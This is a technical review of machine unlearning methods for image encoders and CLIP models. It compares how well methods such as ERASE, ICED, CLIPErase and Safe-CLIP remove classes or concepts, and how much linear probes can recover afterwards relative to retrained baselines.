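A deleted class can still be detectable even when a linear probe recovers none of it. After ERASE deleted a single class from CIFAR-100, a linear probe recovered nothing, but a detector for that class reached an AUC of 80.5%. If the deleted class is one person, such a detector detects that person, so ERASE falls well short of the goal in this case.

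ERASE protects deleted classes better when there are many of them. With 20 deleted, the detector reached 90.4%, but a classifier trained to identify which of the 20 an image belonged to was right only 5.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. After POUR-P, it was right 87% of the time. A customer could therefore often tell that a photograph showed one of the people ERASE had removed, but not which one.

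ERASE-M did much better, with an AUC of 50.4% for the same 20 classes. Over all 21 settings, its AUC against a neural network with two hidden layers averaged 54.1%, compared with 95.1% for POUR-P, 94.3% for ESC and 89.1% for R-ESC. When Cai and colleagues moved only the centres and left the shapes unchanged, ERASE-M's AUC rose to 73.8%. A linear detector reached only 54.6%, as expected from the argument about location and shape.

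### New tasks

ERASE could hide a class perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, but those embeddings would be useless. Cai and colleagues therefore tested the edited embeddings on people, ImageNet classes and 3D shapes that the head had not been trained to recognise. Both versions kept most of the original accuracy. Replacing each embedding with a fixed vector for its target class kept far less, even though the head made the same predictions, so the moved embeddings must retain information about individual images.

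ERASE also kept accuracy high on the retained classes. With 20 classes deleted from CIFAR-100, a linear probe reached 78.1% on the rest after ERASE, 74.7% after POUR-P and 69.6% after R-ESC. This is partly because ERASE makes the head almost certain of its answer for most images, so a new probe can reproduce that answer. This favours tasks that use the head's own classes. The first step may reduce accuracy more on tasks the company hasn't thought of, because it discards everything the head doesn't use. With a head for 100 classes, the edited embeddings can vary in at most 100 independent directions, however many numbers they contain.

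### What the company keeps

ERASE can only hide a class that the company's system still recognises. If someone asked a face service to stop identifying them, the service would have to check every incoming photograph for that person. It could delete the original photographs after setting up the edit, but it would have to keep a mean and a transport map for the person's face. ERASE-M needs stored statistics for every class before anyone makes a request, so a face service would have to keep a profile of each person.

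The encoder's weights also stay unchanged, so they keep whatever they contain from the forgotten data. ERASE and ERASE-M had the lowest membership inference scores of the unlearning methods that Cai and colleagues compared in classification, but those scores are for the edited embeddings. Anyone who obtains the weights can compute the original embeddings and train a classifier on them. Customers who stored embeddings before the deletion can also train a classifier on those. ERASE therefore does not help with an encoder whose weights are already public, such as CLIP.

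## Breaking the link between images and text in CLIP

CLIP does not divide neatly into an encoder and a classifier head, because its text encoder can produce the head. In zero-shot classification, CLIP assigns each image the class name with the nearest text embedding, so the text embeddings serve as the head's weight vectors. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes this as building a classifier "on the fly". The text embeddings can also initialize an ordinary linear head, as *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) explains.

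Users of such a classifier choose the class names themselves, so its owner can't delete a class by removing one output. The owner can instead stop the class name from matching the pictures. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.15 to "truck". If the similarity to "dog" falls to 0.20, CLIP labels the photograph a cat.

This fall doesn't require any change in how the dog photographs relate to one another. If only the text embedding moves, the image embeddings don't change. If the image encoder moves the embeddings of all the dog photographs in the same way, they can still form a separate group.

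Some researchers consider this an advantage. In *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as changing the parts that link vision to language while preserving what the model can do with each separately. But they formally define unlearning as making the model resemble a retrained one, and cutting the link doesn't guarantee that.

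### Changing only the text side

The least demanding option is to change how CLIP embeds the name. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* describes a method by Kravets and Namboodiri that adapts the space shared by text and images without using any images.

A simple edit to the text projection, the linear layer at the end of the text encoder, shows why images aren't necessary. This is a generic example, not Kravets and Namboodiri's own formula:

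$$W' = W + (v - Wt)\,t^{\top}$$

Here W is the projection's weights, t is the vector for "dog" just before the projection, scaled to length one, and v is the new place for "dog" in the shared space. The edited projection sends t to v. Phrases whose vectors are at right angles to t don't move, but related phrases move some of the distance that "dog" does. If the vector for "puppy" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to t, "puppy" moves 80% as far as "dog", which is useful. If "cat" has a similarity of 0.5, it moves half as far, which may damage a class the owner wants to keep.

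Editing only the text encoder leaves every stored image embedding valid and doesn't change the result of any linear probe on the image embeddings. Anyone with a copy of the original text encoder, which is public in CLIP's case, can pair it with the unchanged image encoder to restore the old classifier.

### Changing only the image encoder

In *ICED*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep the text encoder fixed and change the image encoder. They worry that a photograph of an airplane also shows sky and perhaps a runway, so moving its whole embedding can damage those concepts too.

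ICED first has a multimodal language model list what appears in the forgotten images. CLIP's text encoder embeds each item on the list, and ICED then approximates each image embedding z as a mixture of a few of these concepts:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The columns of C are the concept embeddings, w holds the amount of each concept, and the penalty λ sets most amounts to zero. CLIP tends to place image and text embeddings in different regions, so before this step ICED subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding.

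Suppose a photograph's mixture is 0.6 airplane, 0.3 sky and 0.2 runway. ICED sets the weight of "airplane" and its synonyms to zero and trains the image encoder to move the photograph's embedding towards the remaining mixture of sky and runway. A second loss is meant to separate the airplane part from the rest of the embedding, although the formula in the preprint uses the mixture of all the concepts. The third loss is CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss on the retained images.

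Lin and colleagues proved that this edit is selective if the concepts are distinct enough. If the airplane concept has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the query "airplane" and at most 0.1 to another query, removing a weight of 0.6 lowers the airplane score by at least 0.48 and changes the other score by at most 0.06. The proof applies to the edited mixture, which the trained encoder may only approximate.

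They compared ICED with two other methods for CLIP. One, Kravets and Namboodiri's earlier method, uses synthetic images and makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The other comes from *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025). The table shows zero-shot accuracy, in percent, after each method removed airplanes from two CLIP models using CIFAR-10.

| Method | Airplanes, ResNet-50 | Other nine classes | ImageNet | Airplanes, ResNet-101 | Other nine classes | ImageNet |
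|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.1 | 66.6 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.9 | 27.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 25.9 | 1.6 |
| Synthetic images | 67.8 | 68.4 | 53.9 | 3.6 | 75.7 | 55.3 |
| Targeted forgetting | 5.0 | 61.6 | 45.1 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 36.5 |
| ICED | 1.2 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 82.8 | 53.1 |

ICED removed nearly all zero-shot recognition of airplanes and lost about two points on ImageNet. The method with synthetic images worked well on one model and failed completely on the other.

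The higher accuracy on the other nine classes seems to come from extra training on those classes, not from forgetting. Without the contrastive loss on retained images, ICED's accuracy on them with ResNet-50 was 55.9%, below the original 66.6%. Lin and colleagues also judged forgetting mainly by zero-shot accuracy, which can't show whether the image embeddings of airplanes still form a separate cluster.

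### Changing both encoders

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPErase*, argue that changing one encoder alone can distort the shared space, so they change both. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + 3\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim u}\big[f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{txt}}(y)\big] + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The retention module is CLIP's contrastive loss on retained image-caption pairs. The forgetting module lowers the average similarity between forgotten images and their captions. The consistency module penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs on retained data.

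An ablation on CIFAR-100 measured zero-shot accuracy as the team added the modules one at a time.

| Modules | Forgotten classes | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Forgetting | 18.6% | 64.1% |
| Forgetting and retention | 9.4% | 73.1% |
| All three | 0.0% | 90.8% |

The last row is puzzling because the consistency module is supposed to keep the model close to the original, yet adding it raised accuracy on retained classes to 18 points above the original's. Yang and colleagues credit better alignment between images and text, but that doesn't explain why imitating a weaker model would improve that alignment.

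CLIPErase's full loss also has only a small advantage over a simpler one. Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on forgotten pairs and lowers it on retained ones, scored 0.0% and 90.0% in the main CIFAR-100 test, compared with 0.0% and 91.0% for CLIPErase.

Image search was harder. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the original CLIP ranked the correct image first for 28.6% of the captions to be forgotten and 22.8% of those to be retained. CLIPErase reduced these figures to 3.4% and 17.7%, removing most of the unwanted matches but also about a fifth of the wanted ones.

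Like gradient ascent, the forgetting module has no natural stopping point. It could make forgotten pictures of apples less similar to "apple" than ordinary pictures of trucks are, and somebody could then find them by looking for the lowest similarity scores. Sarwar and colleagues describe a loss that avoids this by penalising a forgotten pair only while its similarity is above a chosen threshold.

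CLIPErase's text encoder also works in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder to read prompts but doesn't use its image encoder. With the original text encoder, an object detector found apples in all of the images generated from captions that mentioned them. With CLIPErase's encoder, it found them in 2%. For elephants, the figure fell from 88% to 6%.

### Redirecting unsafe content

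In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) try to move the embedding of an unsafe caption or image to that of a harmless version of the same scene.

This requires sets of four items: a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. To build 165,000 sets, the team fine-tuned a language model to turn harmless captions into unsafe ones in twenty categories, such as violence, nudity and drug use, and then illustrated them with an image generator. Two losses move the embeddings of unsafe items towards those of their safe counterparts, one within each encoder and the other across the two encoders. Two more keep safe items near their original embeddings and keep safe images matched to their captions.

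To test the result on real pictures, the team mixed 1,000 unsafe images with 10,000 ordinary ones and searched them with unsafe captions. They also used unsafe images to search for captions. The table shows how often the top result was unsafe. The second set of images depicts subjects such as harm and discrimination.

| Model | Nude images, searched by caption | Harm and discrimination, searched by caption | Captions, searched by nude image |
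|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 57.1% | 47.8% | 65.6% |
| CLIP trained on filtered data | 55.6% | 64.0% | 61.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.4% | 16.7% | 28.8% |

The middle row matters for the choice of standard because its model is a rough substitute for a retrained encoder. Its developers trained it on DataComp, a web collection from which they had filtered unsafe content, but it still retrieved unsafe images about as often as the original, or more often. The filter may have missed a lot, and the two models' training data also differed in other ways. Even so, Safe-CLIP probably does something that retraining would not. That is sensible for a safer search engine, but it isn't evidence that Safe-CLIP has lost the influence of particular photographs.

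Redirection can also damage the rest of the embedding space. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report that Safe-CLIP lowers zero-shot accuracy by about 22%. They attribute this to its fixed pairs of unsafe and safe captions, which can differ widely in meaning. One pair matches a gun on a table next to a child with a cake next to fruit. Safe-CLIP also pushes the unsafe item away from every other safe caption in the batch, including ones that would suit it better. SafeR-CLIP instead picks the safe caption nearest in meaning and pushes the item away only from its own unsafe caption. Yousaf and colleagues say this recovers up to 8% of zero-shot accuracy.

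### Removing "dog" from CLIP and MERU

*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* provides the clearest evidence about what remains after the link between images and text is broken. Pujol Vidal and colleagues applied Alignment Calibration, which pushes matching pairs apart while keeping embeddings spread out, to a small CLIP model and a related model, MERU.

MERU places embeddings in hyperbolic space, where the amount of space grows exponentially with distance from a central point. This suits hierarchies, because a general idea such as "animal" can sit near the centre with many specific images further out. MERU also gives each caption a cone-shaped region that should contain the images the caption describes. For MERU, the team replaced cosine similarity with hyperbolic distance, added a loss that moves forgotten images towards the edge of their caption's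 cone, and pulled forgotten pairs towards the centre.

Both models had been trained on RedCaps, a dataset of captioned images from Reddit. The forget set was about 512,000 image-caption pairs from forums about dogs. The retain set probably still contained some dog images, since it included general animal forums.

The next table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of cat and dog breeds. The rows for further training are for models that simply continued training, with or without the dog forums.

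| Model | CIFAR-10 dogs | Other CIFAR-10 classes | Dog breeds | Cat breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 66.4 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, further training on all data | 48.1 | 58.9 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, further training without dogs | 63.6 | 60.6 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| CLIP, Alignment Calibration | 21.2 | 58.7 | 31.5 | 74.9 |
| MERU, original | 94.6 | 38.1 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| MERU, further training on all data | 73.0 | 56.4 | 65.9 | 75.2 |
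| MERU, further training without dogs | 95.7 | 41.7 | 65.8 | 71.8 |
| MERU, adapted Alignment Calibration | 0.0 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 |

In CLIP, Alignment Calibration cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 dogs from 66.4% to 21.2% and barely affected the other classes. Further training without the dogs hardly lowered accuracy on them, but further training on all the data lowered it by 18 points. Pujol Vidal and colleagues used only one random seed, so some of the fall after unlearning may be ordinary variation between training runs.

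MERU forgot more thoroughly than CLIP, but the fall in its accuracy on dogs from 94.6% to zero exaggerates the difference. The original MERU labelled too many images as dogs, including many horses, so it scored very well on dogs and badly on everything else. The breeds are a fairer comparison. There, MERU lost 60 points of accuracy on dogs and six on cats, while CLIP lost 42 on dogs and none on cats. Removing several concepts at once also worked better in MERU. After the team removed dogs, cats, food and plants together, accuracy on the cat and dog breeds was 28.7% for MERU and 64.0% for CLIP.

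The team then took the image encoders from which they had removed only dogs, froze them, and trained linear probes on labelled images, including dogs. The table compares the probes with zero-shot classification for dogs alone. STL-10 is a set of somewhat larger photographs.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | MERU, zero-shot | MERU, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.2 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
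| STL-10 | 83.1 | 92.4 | 38.0 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds | 31.5 | 87.5 | 10.8 | 86.7 |

The probes recognised dogs almost as well as the other CIFAR-10 classes, on which they reached 89.9% for CLIP and 89.3% for MERU. MERU's advantage in zero-shot forgetting disappeared with the probes. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that Alignment Calibration breaks the association with the text but preserves the visual features. They did not probe the original models or retrain any without dogs, so these results can't show whether unlearning made dogs harder to separate, or whether a retrained encoder would separate them equally well.

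The CLIP model that misclassifies most CIFAR-10 dogs still classifies 83.1% of STL-10 dogs correctly, so a zero-shot test on a single dataset can make the link between images and text look more thoroughly broken than it is.

### Where a broken link is enough

Whether cutting the link is enough depends mostly on which encoder a system uses.

| Use | Encoders needed | Effect of cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
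| Zero-shot labelling | Both | CLIP gives the image another label |
| Searching images by text | Both | Forgotten images stop appearing for that text |
| Generating images from a prompt | Text | The concept disappears only if the text encoder changed |
| Searching with an example image | Image | Similar images can still appear |
| Training a new head | Image | The head can still learn the concept |

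If a service offers only labelling and text search, breaking the link between images and text may be enough to satisfy the request. When the complaint is that typing a person's name brings up their photographs, the harm comes from the association between name and face, and removing it leaves the rest of the search engine intact. But the owner needs to test synonyms and descriptions as well as the name.

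The argument is much weaker once other people can obtain image embeddings. Someone with a few photographs of the person can average their embeddings and search with the result in place of the missing text embedding. This works as long as the embeddings of the person's photographs remain close together. CLIP's weights are public, so an owner who releases an edited version can't assume that users will only give it text.

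### Vision encoders inside larger models

Many vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Changing the encoder can therefore change the answers even if the language model stays the same. When Poppi and colleagues put Safe-CLIP's image encoder into one such model, LLaVA, the share of unsafe descriptions of nude images fell from 62.6% to 26.7%.

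Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, argue that changing the language part often teaches a model only to avoid a name. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with three billion parameters, by trying to make it forget three of ten celebrities. After an existing method called NPO had changed both parts, the model did not give the celebrities' names in 98.7% of open questions, but it still answered yes 98.7% of the time when asked whether the picture showed that person.

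The unlearning method HFRU trains only the vision encoder. It pairs images to be forgotten with captions that contain the wrong name or object, then uses reinforcement learning to penalise the forgotten word and reward a correct but more general one. After training, the model did not give the name in 99.7% of open questions and did not confirm it in 96.3% of yes-or-no questions. It still confirmed 99.3% of the people it was meant to remember. Training on the wrong captions alone made 87% of the model's answers irrelevant to the picture, and the full method reduced this to about 1%.

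Changing the vision encoder isn't enough by itself. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026), RAZOR, another method that changes only this encoder, stopped the model from answering "yes" for only 7% of the forgotten faces. NPO also behaved quite differently in that comparison and made the model deny nearly everyone's identity. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up each method.

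HFRU's success also depends on the language model staying fixed. The reward is based on that model's output, so the encoder only has to produce embeddings that this model no longer identifies as the forgotten person. As with the dogs in CLIP, the person's photographs could still form a group that a new classifier would recognise.

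## What a new classifier recovers, and what that proves

Most of the evidence about what a new classifier recovers after unlearning comes from encoders trained with labels. After a class is unlearned from such an encoder, the existing classifier's accuracy on that class can fall to zero while a new classifier trained on the embeddings still recognises nearly every image of it. Researchers largely agree on this but disagree about what it proves, because a new classifier can often recognise the class even when the encoder was retrained without it.

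### Deleted classes in labelled networks

Gao and colleagues deleted classes from networks trained with labels, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. They then trained a linear probe on every class, including the deleted ones. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on the deleted classes. In the last column, the network had unlearned these classes by training on random labels, and its own head then classified fewer than 1% of their images correctly.

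| Dataset and classes deleted | Original | Retrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0 | 67.3 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 |

After unlearning with random labels, the accuracy of a new classifier (the probe) was within four points of the original network's in five of the six cases. When Gao and colleagues tracked the unlearning of airplanes step by step, the existing head's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the probe's stayed high throughout.

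On CIFAR-10, training only the head on random labels worked as well as training the whole network. Accuracy was zero on the deleted class and about 93% on the others, even though the embeddings had not changed.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, which came out in a journal in 2026, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They deleted 100 random classes from a labelled ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then compared its embeddings with those of the original and retrained networks. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that Yong and colleagues also use. In its linear form it is

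$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top} \rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top} \rVert\, \lVert YY^{\top} \rVert}$$

The rows of X are one network's embeddings of a set of images, with their average subtracted, and the rows of Y are the other network's embeddings of the same images. XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of embeddings from the first network, so CKA is the cosine between the two networks' lists of pairwise similarities. Rotating or uniformly stretching an embedding space doesn't change the score.

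Every unlearned network had embeddings closer to the original's than to the retrained network's. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn produced embeddings that resembled neither, and plots of them showed badly scattered classes. Kim and colleagues then repeated the unlearning, changing only the last layer. The embeddings and output accuracy were much the same as after full unlearning, which suggests that most of the methods work mainly by changing the last layer.

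Comparing with the original is slightly unfair to approximate unlearning, though. An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, which carry over the effects of random choices in the original training, while a retrained network starts afresh with new ones. The unlearned network will therefore inevitably be somewhat more similar to the original, and the retrained network also shares 900 classes with the original. It is more informative to compare the unlearned network with the range of results from several retrained networks.

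### How much a retrained network reveals

Yong and colleagues made this comparison for CKA with their ten retrained networks. They also trained linear probes in an experiment that deleted one class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 trained with labels. Amnesiac unlearning trains the network on random labels for the deleted images, SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for those images, and Boundary Shrink reassigns the images to neighbouring classes. All figures are percentages.

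| Network | Existing head, deleted class | Probe, deleted class | Probe, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 98.1 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 85.2 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 23.9 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 96.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.1 |

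SSD, Amnesiac and both versions of POUR left the existing head with almost no accuracy on the class, but a new head recovered 70% to 83% of it, far more than a new head recovered from the retrained network. UNSIR and Boundary Shrink came closer to the retrained network's figure, but they also hurt performance on the other classes.

SCRUB is the exception. Its probe results almost match retraining on both the deleted class and the rest, but its embeddings do not. For images of the deleted class, pairs of retrained networks mostly had CKA scores between 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB scored 0.52 against the retrained networks, lower than the 0.58 for the original network before unlearning. SCRUB also failed to suppress the deleted class on harder problems. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the existing head still had 68% accuracy on that class.

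Yong and colleagues then measured how quickly a network relearned the class from five of its images. They counted a network as recovered once it recognised at least 90% of the class's test images.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
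| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned faster than the retrained networks and kept more of their accuracy, as one would expect if they still contained information from the deleted images. SCRUB's speed is not comparable because its accuracy on everything else was 0%, so it may have just learned to call every picture an airplane. Amnesiac didn't relearn at all, although a probe had recovered 75% of the class from it. Relearning and probing therefore rank the methods differently, and neither fully measures what remains.

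### Which layers change

Some methods try to forget more precisely by choosing which weights to change. SalUn, for instance, changes only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the images to be forgotten. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether this choice helps. They compared changing SalUn's half, a random half and every weight, with the same loss, starting network and training schedule. On each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they deleted ten classes, one at a time, from a ResNet-18 trained with labels, using three random seeds per class.

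The choice changed the CIFAR-10 results by no more than 0.2 points. In all three versions, the existing head's accuracy on the deleted class was zero, and a linear probe recovered about 98% of the class. A linear probe on the retrained network recovered 91.8%.

The gradients help explain this. Before any weight had changed, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the last two of the network's four main blocks and the head, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network. SalUn's choice of weights also depended little on the class to be forgotten. Agreement between two selections was measured as the number of weights they share divided by the number in either. Two random halves of the weights score 0.33 on average. SalUn's selections for different CIFAR-10 classes scored 0.40, as did a class's selection compared with one based on the retained images.

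Habbati and colleagues then froze the last block and the head, so unlearning could change only the earlier layers. The existing head's accuracy on the deleted class still fell to between 0% and 4%, which suggests that forgetting at the output doesn't depend on changing the late layers.

The next table compares two ways of recovering the class, with results in percent. The prototype test averages the embeddings of five images of the class and assigns each new image to the nearest class centre.

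| Network | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only early layers changed | 96.8 | 92.2 | 59.0 |
| SalUn | 98.0 | 92.5 | 25.5 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 87.4 | 25.4 |

On CIFAR-100, SalUn looks identical to retraining on the prototype test, but a linear probe recovers five points more from SalUn than from the retrained network. Changing the late layers can apparently shift the centre of a class without making the class harder to separate, so the prototype test alone is not enough to show that SalUn matches retraining.

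### The retrained level is not a constant

The recovery rate for a retrained network varies a lot between these studies. For one deleted class of CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained with labels, it is 45.1% in Yong and colleagues' experiment, 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' and 91.8% in Habbati and colleagues'. A recovery of 70% would be well above the retrained level in the first study and below it in the other two.

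Several differences in the set-ups could be responsible. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100 and gave the probe only ten passes at a low learning rate. They scored the probe on the same deleted images it had been trained on, so a result as low as 45% suggests that longer training might have raised the score. Habbati and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and averaged over all ten classes. Their CIFAR-100 probes recovered about 90% of the deleted classes, although the networks classified only 72% to 74% of retained images correctly, so their figures are hard to compare with those from other papers.

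A probe can even recover a class better from an encoder retrained without that class than from the original. In Gao and colleagues' results for one class of CIFAR-100, the probe recovered 85.2% from the retrained network and 75.0% from the original. Cai and colleagues' combined score, which falls as recovery rises, was 43.8 for the original network and 29.9 for the retrained one in the same situation, though both figures varied widely with the choice of class.

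One possible explanation is that a network trained with labels packs its training images into tight clusters, while test images spread out more. Images of the deleted class are new to the retrained encoder, so they spread out whether they come from the training set or the test set. A probe might then give the deleted class a larger region, and some test images from other classes would fall into it. The probe scored 74.1% on retained classes, compared with 76.0% for the retrained network's own head, which fits this explanation, but adding another class could also have lowered the accuracy.

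### Why more accurate networks reveal more

Cai and colleagues measured recovery from retrained networks more widely, in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of deleted classes. On CIFAR-100, a linear probe recovered 75.50% of the deleted classes from a retrained ResNet-18 and 4.61% from the same network with random weights. The second figure is what a probe can recover from raw image patterns alone, so almost all of the 75.50% must come from what the encoder learned from other classes.

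Recovery was also higher where the original network was more accurate. This could mean only that some datasets are easier, since a network that identifies traffic signs almost perfectly would probably also separate a sign it had never seen. But Cai and colleagues also followed networks during retraining, where the dataset stays the same, and recovery rose along with accuracy on the retained classes.

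This matters for Habbati and colleagues' study, which trained the original networks for 182 passes but the retrained ones for only 40. Longer retraining might have raised the retrained networks' figure and narrowed the gap of about five or six points that seemed to show remaining influence. For a fair comparison, the reference should be about as well trained as the encoder being tested.

Retraining lowers recovery substantially in some tasks. After Cai and colleagues retrained supervised networks without five classes of PASCAL VOC, a new classifier's score on those classes fell from 67.6 to 42.3 for labelling pixels and from 63.4 to 40.1 for drawing boxes around objects.

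Their overall average obscures such differences. Over the 21 main classification settings, a linear probe recovered 80.1% from the original embeddings and 78.4% after "retraining". In 12 of those settings, only the head was new and the encoder was frozen, so the embeddings were the same. The results for networks retrained from scratch are much better evidence.

### How an encoder separates a class it never saw

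An encoder doesn't need a special feature for each class. Suppose one number in an embedding measures how strongly an image suggests wheels, and another how strongly it suggests wings. An encoder trained on cars, birds and ships might place cars at (1, 0), birds at (0, 1) and ships at (0, 0). Given its first picture of an airplane, it may output (0.8, 0.8). A new classifier that adds the two numbers and checks whether the total is above 1.3 will recognise airplanes and reject the other three classes. The classifier only has to learn from labelled airplane pictures which combination of existing features to look for.

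If this explanation is right, recovery should fall when an owner also removes the classes from which the encoder learned those features. Gao and colleagues' table is consistent with this. They deleted ten CIFAR-100 classes together, which made up two whole families of related classes. Recovery from the retrained network was 60.9%, compared with 85.2% for a single class. However, a probe also has to tell the ten deleted classes apart, which could explain part of the fall.

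Kim and colleagues use the same idea to make a harder test. They argue that deleting random classes makes the test too easy to pass, because the encoder can learn much the same features from similar classes that remain. They therefore also delete the 100 ImageNet classes most relevant to a later task, such as identifying bird species, and measure how well the encoder still performs that task. An encoder that has lost the influence of those images should differ more clearly from the original.

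An encoder trained with labels can also discard features that don't help distinguish its classes. For example, training on automobiles but not trucks does nothing to preserve the difference between a car's boot and a truck's cargo bed, though a new head might still separate the two.

### Why contrastive training makes recovery likely

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to preserve such distinctions. Photographs of two different automobiles form a negative pair, so the encoder must learn features that distinguish them. Details of shape that a classifier trained on labels could ignore help with this, and they may also separate trucks from automobiles. The main exceptions are details that the random alterations destroy. For example, SimCLR distorts colours, so its encoder may fail to separate categories that differ only in colour.

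Luthra and colleagues provide part of the theory by bounding the difference between contrastive training and a version that uses labels. The bound holds for any way of dividing the training images into classes of limited size, so the encoder can be trained without specifying which categories people will later care about. But the result applies only to images in the training set, so it doesn't cover a class that the owner removed before training.

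A second result from the same paper applies to any fixed encoder and any set of classes, including ones it never saw. It limits the error of a classifier trained on m labelled examples from each of C′ classes:

$$\text{error} \le (C' - 1)\left[\,14\,\tilde{V} + \frac{28.5}{m}\,V\right]$$

V is the total variance of a class's embeddings, divided by the squared distance between the centres of two classes. Ṽ includes only the variance along the line joining those centres. Both are averages over all pairs of classes, and m must be at least 10.

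Suppose two classes have centres 2 apart, and embeddings vary around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 128 directions. Then Ṽ is 0.01/4, or 0.0025, and V is 128 times as large, or 0.32. With 100 labelled examples per class, the error is at most 0.035 + 0.091, or about 13%. With 1,000 examples, it is at most about 4%. The classes can spread out widely as long as they spread mostly in directions that don't lead towards each other.

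Contrastive encoders could easily satisfy this condition for a class they never saw, and their good performance on new categories, such as the flower species mentioned earlier, suggests they often do. But the bound doesn't guarantee it. Checking would require measuring the two variances for the deleted class in a retrained encoder, or simply training the probe.

### Two standards for the same number

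The studies above use probe accuracy for different goals. Yong and colleagues treat a retrained encoder as the reference, so a new classifier should recover as much from the unlearned encoder as from the retrained one. Cai and colleagues want a new classifier to recover nothing, and they count retraining as a failure if the classifier still can. Gao and colleagues call retraining the usual gold standard but also welcome methods that leave less to recover. UNSIR with a head of class means leaves much less of a deleted CIFAR-10 class than retraining does. Gao and colleagues count this as a success, but by Yong and colleagues' standard the encoder has changed too much.

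Recovery clearly above the retrained level suggests that the deleted data still influences the encoder, if the two encoders were trained similarly and perform equally well on the retained classes. The result must also fall outside the normal variation between retrained encoders. If ten retrained encoders score between 66% and 74%, an unlearned encoder that scores 85% probably retains information from the deleted images, but one that scores 75% may not.

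When recovery matches the retrained level, the encoder's general skill is enough to explain it. This does not prove that the influence has gone, as SCRUB's mismatched geometry shows. The test is also weakest for the best encoders. If a probe recovers 98% of a class from the original encoder and 96% from a retrained one, complete forgetting would lower recovery by only two points. This may often be true of contrastive encoders. Class recovery would then reveal little about influence, and the owner would need other tests, such as membership inference.

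Recovery far below the retrained level is also a problem because it can reveal that somebody deleted the class. Cai and colleagues tested a face encoder on 100 people. A linear probe recognised about 99% of one person's photographs from the original embeddings and none after ERASE, while it still recognised almost everyone else. A customer who trained that probe could reasonably guess that the person had asked to be removed.

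ERASE-M makes individual embeddings of the deleted person hard to distinguish from other people's, but a customer with labelled photographs can still see that the classifier fails for only one person. The same is true of any method that makes one class unrecognisable without affecting similar classes.

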